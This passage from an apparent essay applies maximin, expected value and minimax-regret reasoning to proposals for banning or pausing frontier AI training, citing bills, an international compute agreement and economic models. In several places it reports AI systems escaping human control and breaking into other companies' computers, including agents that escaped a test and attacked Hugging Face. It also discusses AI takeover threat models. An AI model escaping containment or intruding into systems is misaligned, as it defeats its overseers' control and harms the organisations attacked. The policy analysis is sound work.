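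Other parts of the draft depend on likelihood and evidence. Recklessness requires a "substantial risk" that the work could produce or help produce superintelligence, although courts would presume such a risk once a developer had materially improved certain AI skills, such as hacking or manipulating people. Before setting safety rules for developers, the minister would have to publish a "precautionary assessment" explaining how the feared harm could come about, how each rule would reduce it, and why the rules go no further than the threat requires, so a merely imagined disaster would not be enough.

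Sobel's own case rests on near certainty. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he writes that if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". Anyone who believes that has little need of maximin, because under almost any decision rule, people should avoid a nearly certain disaster.

The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Its text does contain a test of possibility, which Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, quotes in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). The bill would also prohibit any system with a "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence.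 The first of the six listed traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

Schlangen objects that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research, so the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. This is a good objection to any rule triggered by mere possibility. Almost any advance in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence, so such a rule has no obvious limit. The sponsors have already had to adjust the boundary once. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces a press release in which the AI has to exceed human performance across most domains.

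The sponsors of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence argue mainly from evidence. An announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists recent incidents in which AI systems made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and broke into other companies' computers. The bill's supporters disagree about the odds of catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", a position close to maximin. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, argues instead from high probability, calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course.

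The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt also depends on a probability. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This comparison is powerful if the probability of extinction is anywhere near 10 percent. If the probability were one in a trillion, the comparison would have almost no force, but the maximin argument would be unchanged.

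### If a rival builds it first

If only one country restricts training, another may build the dangerous model instead. The worst outcome of restricting is then also −999, so the options tie under maximin. People who raise this worry usually add that the rival would be less careful. That affects only the probability of catastrophe, which maximin doesn't use, so the options still tie.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 how much time different groups of countries could gain by stopping.

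| Who stops | Who could carry on | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | The nearest Chinese company | About six months |
| The United States and China, without enforcing a halt elsewhere | The next closest developer | Probably a couple of years |
| A worldwide coalition | A secret project, or a country that openly breaks the agreement | Possibly decades |

If only one country pauses training, the worst outcome is as catastrophic as if it had continued, and even advocates of a halt consider that outcome realistic. Cappelen and colleagues likewise argue that a European ban would hardly reduce the total danger, because the United States and China would continue. Countries that did not ban AI could also expect much faster economic growth, which would tempt the others to abandon a ban.

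Both bills allow for this problem by requiring the government to seek an international prohibition, though Sobel admits that his bill may not produce one on its own. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, proposes a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and use deterrence and their control over the supply of AI chips to stop anyone else from building it. He rejects proposals that would only pace development because he thinks they would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

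### What an international agreement changes

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones.

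The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because a limit on computing alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unmonitored run just below 10²² operations could, in a little over four years, match a run that now takes 10²⁴.

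Under this agreement, a rival could build superintelligence only if it obtained enough chips, hid them from inspectors and intelligence agencies, and kept its researchers from talking. Much more would have to go wrong than under a pause by one country, so the catastrophe would be less probable and, in modal maximin's sense, further from the actual world.

The worst case would still be possible under the agreement. Scher and colleagues name secret state projects as one of the main threats to it, and they expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of such projects against the danger of abandoning the agreement. They also decided against destroying existing chips, although doing so could mean that a country that broke the agreement would need ten years or more to build new facilities. They wanted a plan that governments might accept and that preserved safe uses of AI. This is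 a sensible compromise, but someone who cared only about removing the worst case would not have made it.

Plain maximin therefore cannot choose between training and even this agreement, since AI could cause human extinction under both. A maximin rule that counts only realistic or close outcomes can break the tie. If the government judges that a secret project would have to defeat many independent safeguards, it can exclude the catastrophe such a project might cause while still counting the one that ordinary training might cause. This is the best maximin argument for restriction, and it supports a verified worldwide halt much better than a ban in one country. But it requires confidence in safeguards that nobody has tried on this scale.

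Enforcing the agreement could also be dangerous. If sanctions failed, members of the coalition could use other means to disrupt a forbidden project, and an attack on the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. But Cappelen and colleagues observe that competition over AI might also lead the United States and China into nuclear war, even if neither built a very powerful system. So a government that counts the risk of nuclear war against the agreement has to count it against continued training as well.

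### Other disasters that a halt might allow

A halt could also leave humanity without the AI it needs to survive some other threat, such as the plague in the earlier tables. Extinction by plague would be as bad as extinction by AI, but it's harder to show that a halt could realistically cause it. A threat able to kill everyone would have to arrive during the halt, all remaining defences would have to fail, and the forbidden model would have to be able to stop it. The proposed agreement leaves fewer such cases because it permits existing models and specialised AI. A plague that a specialised medical system could stop would not be an objection to the agreement.

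This danger is therefore more remote than a rival's success, though plain maximin counts the two equally. It also complicates the legal argument, because a government could cite the same duty to protect life as a reason to develop better AI. Druzin and colleagues list diseases and natural disasters among the threats that trigger this duty, and they note that UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI against outbreaks. But Sanders's office warns in its announcement that people have already used AI to create new viruses, so further training might make a plague more likely as well as easier to stop.

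The third fear is that progress would stall permanently. Druzin and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, even if people survive. By that definition, a ban that nobody ever lifted might itself count as an existential catastrophe.

But maximin compares how bad outcomes are, not how much potential they waste. Someone who cares about lost potential may think Pettigrew's middling future is almost as terrible as extinction, because both are worth so little compared with a long and happy future. Under maximin, it matters only that the middling future is better. A world that stays at today's level of technology still contains people with lives worth living, so stagnation is a better worst case than extinction unless it later leads to extinction or misery.

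Not every proposal involves permanent stagnation, either. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt once conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest requiring a research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expert agreement that its methods work, and a cautious development project under international monitoring. The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence, although a later Congress could repeal the ban.

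Lasting tyranny is a more serious objection to the claim that restricting training could not end as badly as allowing it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a future in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing could be on a par with extinction. Her concern is AI systems that take most of the world's resources, but a permanent and cruel dictatorship could have the same effect. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the powers required by the agreement they propose, including central control of AI facilities and the tracking of researchers.

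They answer that the present course carries a far greater danger of tyranny, because superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They may well be right, but this means only that tyranny is less likely under the agreement, and plain maximin ignores likelihood. The same applies to secret projects and most of the other dangers discussed here. Restricting training could end as badly as the present course. The claim that it is much less likely to do so is far easier to defend than the claim that it could not, at least for a verified worldwide halt, but anyone who argues from likelihood has stopped using maximin.

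### One training run or a hundred

A precautionary rule might not recommend restricting frontier AI training even if restricting it were perfectly safe, because what the rule recommends can depend on how many training runs the government considers together. Vredenburgh raises this problem in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma.

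Vredenburgh describes the precautionary principle, roughly, as a rule against policies with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". The rule therefore has a threshold. Suppose the government sets it at 1 percent, and that developers plan 100 training runs, each with a 0.0005 chance of ending in catastrophe if the earlier ones have not. Each run has a 0.05 percent chance, far below the threshold. The chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe is

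1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 percent, nearly five times the threshold. As in the earlier example of 40 runs and a de minimis threshold, a government that assesses the runs one at a time will approve all of them, while one that assesses the whole programme will stop it.

The principle doesn't determine which assessment is correct. The government can't simply do what both assessments recommend, because they recommend opposite things. Vredenburgh adds that the threshold is probably vague in practice, so no single slightly better system ever seems to cross it. She thinks that if a single run is also expected to bring large benefits, the principle would probably favour going ahead with it.

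The problem is clearest for dangers that build up slowly. Vredenburgh compares them to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes. Banks gradually hold less cash in reserve until the system can no longer absorb shocks. If AI spreads through armies, governments and markets in the same way, there may be no single system that looks dangerous. In these cases, both the probability and the severity of the possible harm grow with the number of systems.

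Cappelen and colleagues accept that this makes a ban politically difficult, but they think an ideal application of the precautionary principle would still require one at some point. One of their two reasons is that the danger rises as AI develops, so it must eventually pass the threshold. This argument works if later runs are more dangerous than earlier ones, but not in the example above. After 20 safe runs, the twenty-first still has only a 0.05 percent chance of catastrophe, because the earlier dangers are over. A government that considers only the next run would therefore never find that the risk had passed the threshold, however long the programme lasted.

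Their other, better reason is that each year of development builds AI more deeply into society and makes further development harder to stop, so a government should count the future danger that today's decision makes more likely. The last 99 runs together have about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe. If approving the first run raised the chance that developers would carry out all the others by ten percentage points, it would add about 0.48 percentage points to the risk, nearly ten times the run's own 0.05 percent. The total, about 0.53 percent, is still below the 1 percent threshold. The rule would stop the first run only if it raised the chance of the others by about 20 percentage points. Counting later effects therefore reduces the problem, but how much depends on how far one approval makes later runs more likely, which is very hard to estimate.

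Pure maximin avoids the problem because it has no threshold. The worst outcome of a single run is −999, and the worst outcome of the programme, a catastrophe on the first run, is also −999. If restricting guarantees 0, maximin favours restricting whether the government considers one run or 100.

When danger accumulates slowly, maximin allows the first few systems if the government knows they cannot cause a collapse. But it stops the next system as soon as there is any chance that it would trigger one. A threshold rule would allow many more systems.

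Maximin restricted to close worlds also gives the same verdict at every scale, though not always the cautious one. If a catastrophe from each run lies outside the cutoff, so does a catastrophe from the whole programme, because adding runs doesn't bring the nearest catastrophic world any closer. The table assumes that restricting is safe.

| Rule | One run, 0.05% | 100 runs, about 4.9% |
|---|---|---|
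| Threshold of 1% | Train | Restrict |
| Pure maximin | Restrict | Restrict |
| Maximin over close worlds, if the catastrophe is close | Restrict | Restrict |
| Maximin over close worlds, if the catastrophe is remote | Train | Train |

Pure maximin, applied consistently, would also stop small, useful models that almost nobody fears. A threshold is meant to permit those models, but any rule that permits each small risk separately can end up permitting risks that add up to a large one.

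Legislation can deal with part of this, because a law usually covers a whole class of activities. The proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations would stop all 100 runs if they were above it, without anyone having to show that any particular one was too dangerous. But lawmakers would first have to decide to look at the whole series. Vredenburgh doubts that they will, given how short-sighted governments have been about climate change. Cappelen and colleagues had already argued that an accident was more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Sobel, Sanders and Casar all cited that summer's AI break-ins when they presented their bills.

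## Does expected value justify restricting frontier AI training?

In the running example, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe gives training an expected value of −99, so the expected value rule favours restricting by a wide margin. But the example assumes that restricting removes the danger, that it forgoes only 1 unit of value, and that catastrophe has a value of −999. People who accept the expected value rule can still disagree about AI because they reject one or more of these assumptions.

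Many proposed restrictions would also end at some point. Suppose a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from p to q, after which training goes ahead. Waiting costs a fraction d of the gain B, and L is still the loss from catastrophe. The pause has the higher expected value when

p − q > d(1 − q) × B ÷ (B + L)

If d is 1, the gain is lost for good, and the formula becomes the earlier one for a prohibition. With the running example's numbers, a pause that gives up a twentieth of the gain is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in 20,000.

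The answer therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, how far restriction lowers it, how much the delayed benefits are worth, and whose lives count in B and L. The published models differ mostly on the last two.

### Growth against survival

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can run advanced AI for T years. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Expected welfare is then proportional to

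e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of surviving. The second, u(c), is the worth of a year of life at consumption c, with death set at zero. The planner should keep the AI running until

v(c) = g ÷ δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. One more year of AI costs δ × v in expected loss of life and brings g in extra consumption.

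Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1 percent, the ratio is 10, and the planner should run the AI until v rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by γ. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant, much as Bernoulli proposed. Consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

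The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, Jones's utility function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore raise the value of being alive by at most a sixth, which is small compared with losing all of it to extinction.

Jones's second model is a choice between never adopting AI and adopting it at a single, immediate risk of extinction. Adopting it is worthwhile if that risk is below

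δ* = 1 − U(no AI) ÷ U(AI)

where U is everyone's discounted welfare over time. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

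Today's utility of 6 is one-seventh below the ceiling. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap anyway, once later years are discounted, so unlimited consumption is worth a risk of at most one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

Longer lives change the answer far more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones points out that this benefit is measured in the same units as the loss from extinction, so its value doesn't fall as people get richer. At the AI researchers' median estimate of a 10 percent risk, a planner with γ at 2 or 3 should refuse AI that only makes people richer but accept AI that also doubles their life expectancy.

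The effect of longer lives depends partly on how the planner counts people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster. When he discounts the future much less, the risk the planner would accept for unlimited consumption, with γ at 2, falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same but rises from 30 to 91 percent if the death rate halves. The rise occurs because population growth is half a percentage point higher, and this compounds forever. Anyone who doubts that adding people makes the world better has good reason to reject that result.

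Jones mentions waiting for safer AI, but neither of his models includes it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI bringing 30 percent growth. The pause reduces welfare in most of his cases. It helps only when γ is low and either the planner barely discounts the future or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. A planner with a low γ is less cautious but can gain more from the pause, because they would run the AI for decades and so have much more danger to reduce. Houlden also allows for ordinary growth when the AI is off, which shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 in a case close to Jones's logarithmic one.

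### What a planner would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find much less tolerance for risk. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year, and AI raises growth to 30 percent. The planner should then accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28 percent. With logarithmic utility the limit is 45 percent, and with γ at 2 it is about 0.001 percent.

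For γ above 1, these limits are far below Jones's, mainly because the two models set zero utility at different points. Jones chooses his scale so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when people consume the bare minimum for survival. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. People that far above the minimum are already so close to maximum utility that AI can hardly make them better off. If the multiple were 50, the same equations would give a limit of about 9 percent with γ at 1.5 and about 1 percent with γ at 2. The 0.28 percent limit depends too heavily on this assumption to serve as a safety standard, although the lower limits still support caution.

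Growiec and Prettner also calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year for ever, to remove the risk while keeping the benefits of AI. They do this for logarithmic utility, the less cautious case. For an immediate risk p, the share works out as

1 − e^(−p(ln C₀ + g ÷ ρ))

where C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum, g is growth with AI, and ρ is the discount rate. Removing a 10 percent risk is worth 87.5 percent of consumption a year. This result depends less on the scale, since a multiple of 50 would still give 75 percent. For a 1 percent immediate risk together with a 1 percent risk of extinction after 50 years, the planner would pay about a quarter of consumption, and at least a tenth at every growth and discount rate they try.

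These figures are what the planner would pay for safe AI, not for going without AI. The planner who would pay 87.5 percent to remove a 10 percent risk would still rather take that risk than never have AI. But on the same assumptions, the planner should accept a temporary halt of up to about eight years if it removed the whole risk. With γ at 1.5, even a permanent ban is better than a 10 percent risk.

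*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about spending while counting only people alive now. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove only a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of output each year for ten years. Across ten million combinations of assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent, but in a third of them the best amount is nothing, because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it. For the same reasons, a restriction on training might not be justified.

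### Waiting while people die

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only people alive now, and he gives them much more to gain. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 more years to live on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more years on average when

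(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any probability of catastrophe below about 97 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would make lives very long. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

People can also wait for safer AI, but some of them will die while waiting. Let P be the current probability of catastrophe, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m the yearly death rate. Leaving out the small value of the extra year itself, more waiting is worthwhile in Bostrom's model as long as

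r × P > m × (1 − P)

The left side is the risk that waiting removes, and the right side is the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. Bostrom's m is 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. If safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent of its current level each year, r is about 0.105, and waiting stops being worthwhile once P falls to about 19 percent.

He then varies how much the extra years are worth. A discount rate, which gives less weight to distant centuries, favours waiting. So does diminishing utility, which makes the thousandth extra year worth less than the tenth. A better life after launch favours hurrying. The table gives the best delay when safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year.

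| Version of the model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Years of life only** | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| **3% yearly discount** | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| **Same discount, life twice as good after launch** | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| **As above, with diminishing utility** | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

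Even in the last row, where people are averse to risk, they launch when the chance of killing everyone is still around 20 percent.

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of the world's population dies each year, but the 170,000 daily deaths he cites amount to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent. The model's rate is higher because it spreads the deaths of everyone alive now evenly over time, although most of them will die decades from now. With the actual rate, waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 7 percent. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so this supports a delay of years more clearly than one of many decades.

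The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and very poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so they gain most from an early launch. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours an earlier date, but he accepts that people could reasonably wait much longer if other research produced effective treatments for ageing first.

### A short delay, late in development

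How much a pause helps depends on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it fully, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one of his schedules, where such a system already exists, safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause ends at one of these slowdowns, after less than four months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent.

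In several other schedules, it is best to move quickly through the earlier years of development, when safety work is slower, and wait only at the end. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions, expected value is higher if deployment is restricted and most of the training before it is not.

That conclusion holds only if developers can contain a dangerous system while they study it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test. If a system can cause a catastrophe in the laboratory, the pause has to come before the training run that creates it, when researchers have only weaker systems to study. The fast early gains in Bostrom's schedule might then be unavailable.

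Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early, so that people refuse to pause again when it matters. Work might move to military projects or less careful countries. Chips and methods might keep improving, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. In the formula for a pause, these problems reduce the gap between p and q or reverse it. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which would raise d to 1. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use its lead to work on safety, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. However, he notes that any lead is currently only months long.

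### Surgery or a reckless taxi

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares it to a taxi driver offering to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Nearly everyone would refuse. Writing as OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5, Häggström thinks the company had an even stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because nobody could estimate the odds reliably, eight billion lives were at stake, and the company hadn't asked those people.

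The two comparisons differ mainly in how much people lose by refusing. The taxi passengers lose five minutes, while the patient who refuses surgery dies. If the taxi were taking someone to hospital who would die on the way without the jump, jumping might be a reasonable risk. The taxi is the better comparison for most AI releases, because they don't cure ageing. Surgery is a fair comparison only for a system that would bring the medical advances Bostrom describes.

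Häggström's point about permission holds either way. A patient accepts the risk of surgery for himself, whereas an AI developer imposes risk on everybody. Giving each person a veto would block almost every large project, so Häggström asks instead for democratic consent from voters who understand the danger. An expected value calculation leaves out consent unless it counts the wrong of acting without consent as part of the outcome.

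A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks this should weigh heavily, but he won't call the release wrong on that basis alone, because such calculations can lead to fanaticism. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, since the risks would add up as they did over the 100 training runs.

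*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, who developed the argument with Matthew Connolly, states that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark. Roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. He also argues that people who dismiss the danger should carry the heavier burden of proof, because a false reassurance would do far more harm than a false alarm.

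The break-even formula supports the general rule, but it doesn't support one in ten million as a limit for AI unless the loss is about ten million times the gain. A rule for when to take a danger seriously isn't enough to decide when to forbid the activity, because that also depends on the gain, B. Price's argument is a good reason to investigate the danger and to distrust casual dismissals, but a case for restricting training needs an estimate of what would be lost by restricting it.

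The same gap appears when people borrow a calculation that Gowers gives in support of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This is a convincing argument for the institute, which requires little beyond some mathematicians' time. A pause in AI training could do much more harm. At 170,000 deaths a day, eight million people die in about seven weeks. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save more lives in expectation than it lost.

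That is a demanding test, because it assumes AI would prevent every death from the day it launched. If AI prevented only a tenth of them, a one-year delay would need to lower the risk by under 0.08 points. If AI instead gave people 20 more years rather than 1,400, each person who died during the delay would lose 20 years, while the average person would lose 60 in an extinction. The delay would then need to lower the risk by about 0.25 points.

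### Future generations and AI successors

Counting future generations changes the calculation much more than any of these adjustments. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, as in the earlier example, 62 million deaths equal the expected loss from a one in 1.6 billion chance of extinction. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than that.

The main reason against a long halt would then be the risk that humanity goes extinct from another cause in the meantime. Growiec and Prettner think humanity could probably expect to survive natural dangers for at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. Suppose the expected time is 10,000 years and AI would end all those other dangers. Each year of waiting then carries a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, so to be worthwhile, a halt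 has to lower the risk from AI by at least 0.01 percentage points a year. That is far less than the 0.76 points needed when only present people count.

This argument for a long halt assumes that an AI takeover would destroy the value of the future, as a large enough asteroid would. But an asteroid might leave no intelligent life at all, while AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation of their own. If they were conscious and had good lives, a utilitarian who gives no special weight to the human species would have to count those lives. Let F be the value of humanity's future and a the expected value of an AI civilisation as a fraction of it. The long-term loss from a takeover is then

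(1 − a) × F

The long-term case for delay therefore works only if a is less than 1. If a is 1, the deaths of everyone alive are still a disaster, but the calculation again depends on the interests of present people, who also lose from delay.

One reason to think a is below 1 is that humans are certainly conscious and AI systems may not be. This reason is weaker for people who believe that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, since they should expect some future AI to be conscious. A second reason is that children inherit much of their parents' culture and many of their values, so future humans will probably care about much of what people care about now, while AI systems that had just killed everyone probably wouldn't. Defenders of impartiality can answer that developers train AI on human writing, and that preferring human values because they are human is the bias in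 question. A person can also believe that the present generation owes its successors an inheritance and has no right to hand it to machines. That may be true, but it adds a duty to the expected value calculation.

F is so large that it favours delay unless a is extremely close to 1. Even if a is 0.99, the loss is equivalent to 10¹⁵ lives. Someone with no idea whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one has no grounds for setting a at exactly 1 or for assuming that it is below 1.

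A better reply is that delay doesn't rule out AI successors. It gives people time to find out whether such systems would be conscious and what they would want, and a few decades are a negligible part of a future that might last a billion years. Even someone who would welcome AI successors therefore has reason to support a long halt, though not a permanent ban, provided other dangers stay low in the meantime.

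The table gives combinations of assumptions under which expected value favours each policy. It favours a long halt if the first two assumptions and at least one of the last two hold.

| | Train now | Delay briefly | Halt for decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of catastrophe** | About 1% or less, or much higher if waiting wouldn't reduce it | Roughly 5% to 50% | About 10% or more, or much lower if future generations count |
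| **Effect of restricting** | Little or none, because rivals continue or safety work stalls | A large fall in risk within months or a few years, then slow progress | A steady fall in risk for decades, with nearly every country taking part |
| **Value of what is delayed** | Centuries of extra life for people alive now | Much longer lives, at a cost of under 1% of people for each year of waiting | Mostly extra consumption, which adds little to lives that are already good |
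| **Whose lives count** | Only people alive now | Only people alive now | Future generations as well, with an AI civilisation worth less than a human one |

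## What do rules between the two recommend?

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who find both maximin and expected value too extreme. Like maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret ignore probability, but they depend on more than the worst outcome. Maxmin expected utility uses a range of probabilities when nobody can defend a single figure. Risk-weighted expected utility uses a single figure but gives bad outcomes extra weight.

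### Averaging the best and worst cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested that people who can't assign probabilities should consider each option's best outcome as well as its worst. They choose a number α between 0 and 1 to represent how pessimistic they are, and give each option the score

α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

When α is 1, the rule is maximin. When α is 0, only the best outcome matters.

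In the running example, training scores 1 − 1000α and restricting scores 0, so the government restricts if α is above 0.001. A government that weighs the best and worst cases equally gives training a score of −499, and only an almost perfectly optimistic one would train. The training score has the same form as an expected value with α in place of p, but α measures the government's pessimism and stays the same however likely the catastrophe is.

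Hurwicz's rule shares some of maximin's most awkward recommendations. The safety measure in an earlier example cuts the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.001, but it lowers both the best and the worst outcome by 1, so the rule rejects it at every α. In the example where restricting could end in a plague worth −1500, training has both a better best outcome and a better worst outcome than restricting. The rule therefore favours training at every α, although the model's catastrophe is 50,000 times as likely as the plague.

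### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage thought Wald's rule was too pessimistic. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, trace minimax regret to his 1951 review of Wald's book. An option's regret in a state is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome that any option would have produced in that state. The instruction is:

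choose the option a that minimises maxₛ [best available utility in s − u(a, s)]

| Regret | The model would turn out well | The model would cause a catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train** | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| **Restrict** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The government restricts because 1 is less than 999. With these two options and two states, minimising regret means restricting whenever the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. Maximising expected value leads to the same choice when the chance of catastrophe is one half.

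Minimax regret avoids what may be the most damaging formal objection to maximin. In an earlier table, an unrelated disaster lowered both options' payoffs by 2,000 in the state where the model would turn out well, and the maximin choice switched to training. The regrets stay at 999 and 1 because the disaster lowers the best available payoff in that state by the same amount, so the minimax regret choice does not change.

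The rule also favours the safety measure. Without the measure, the largest regret is 999, in the state where the measure would have prevented the catastrophe. With it, the largest regret is 1, the cost of the measure. But the rule would favour the measure just as strongly if the measure had a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference. Even at those odds, a government following the rule would pay almost 500 units for it.

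An option's regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that yields +2,000 if the model would turn out well and −3,000 if it would cause a catastrophe.

| Regret | The model would turn out well | The model would cause a catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train** | 1,999 | 999 | 1,999 |
| **Restrict** | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| **Crash programme** | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

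The government rejects the crash programme, but it also switches its choice from restriction to ordinary training. Maximin satisfies Milnor's condition that adding an option must not change how the old ones compare, but this switch violates it. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extravagant option.

Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one, but they don't think decision theory shows that it is more intelligent than maximin or expected value. They think intelligence matters most in drawing up a realistic list of states. Too short a list reflects unjustified certainty, and too long a list ignores credible information. Minimax regret has the same difficulty that Levi's serious possibilities raised for maximin, since adding one state to the list can change the largest regret.

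### The least favourable credible probability

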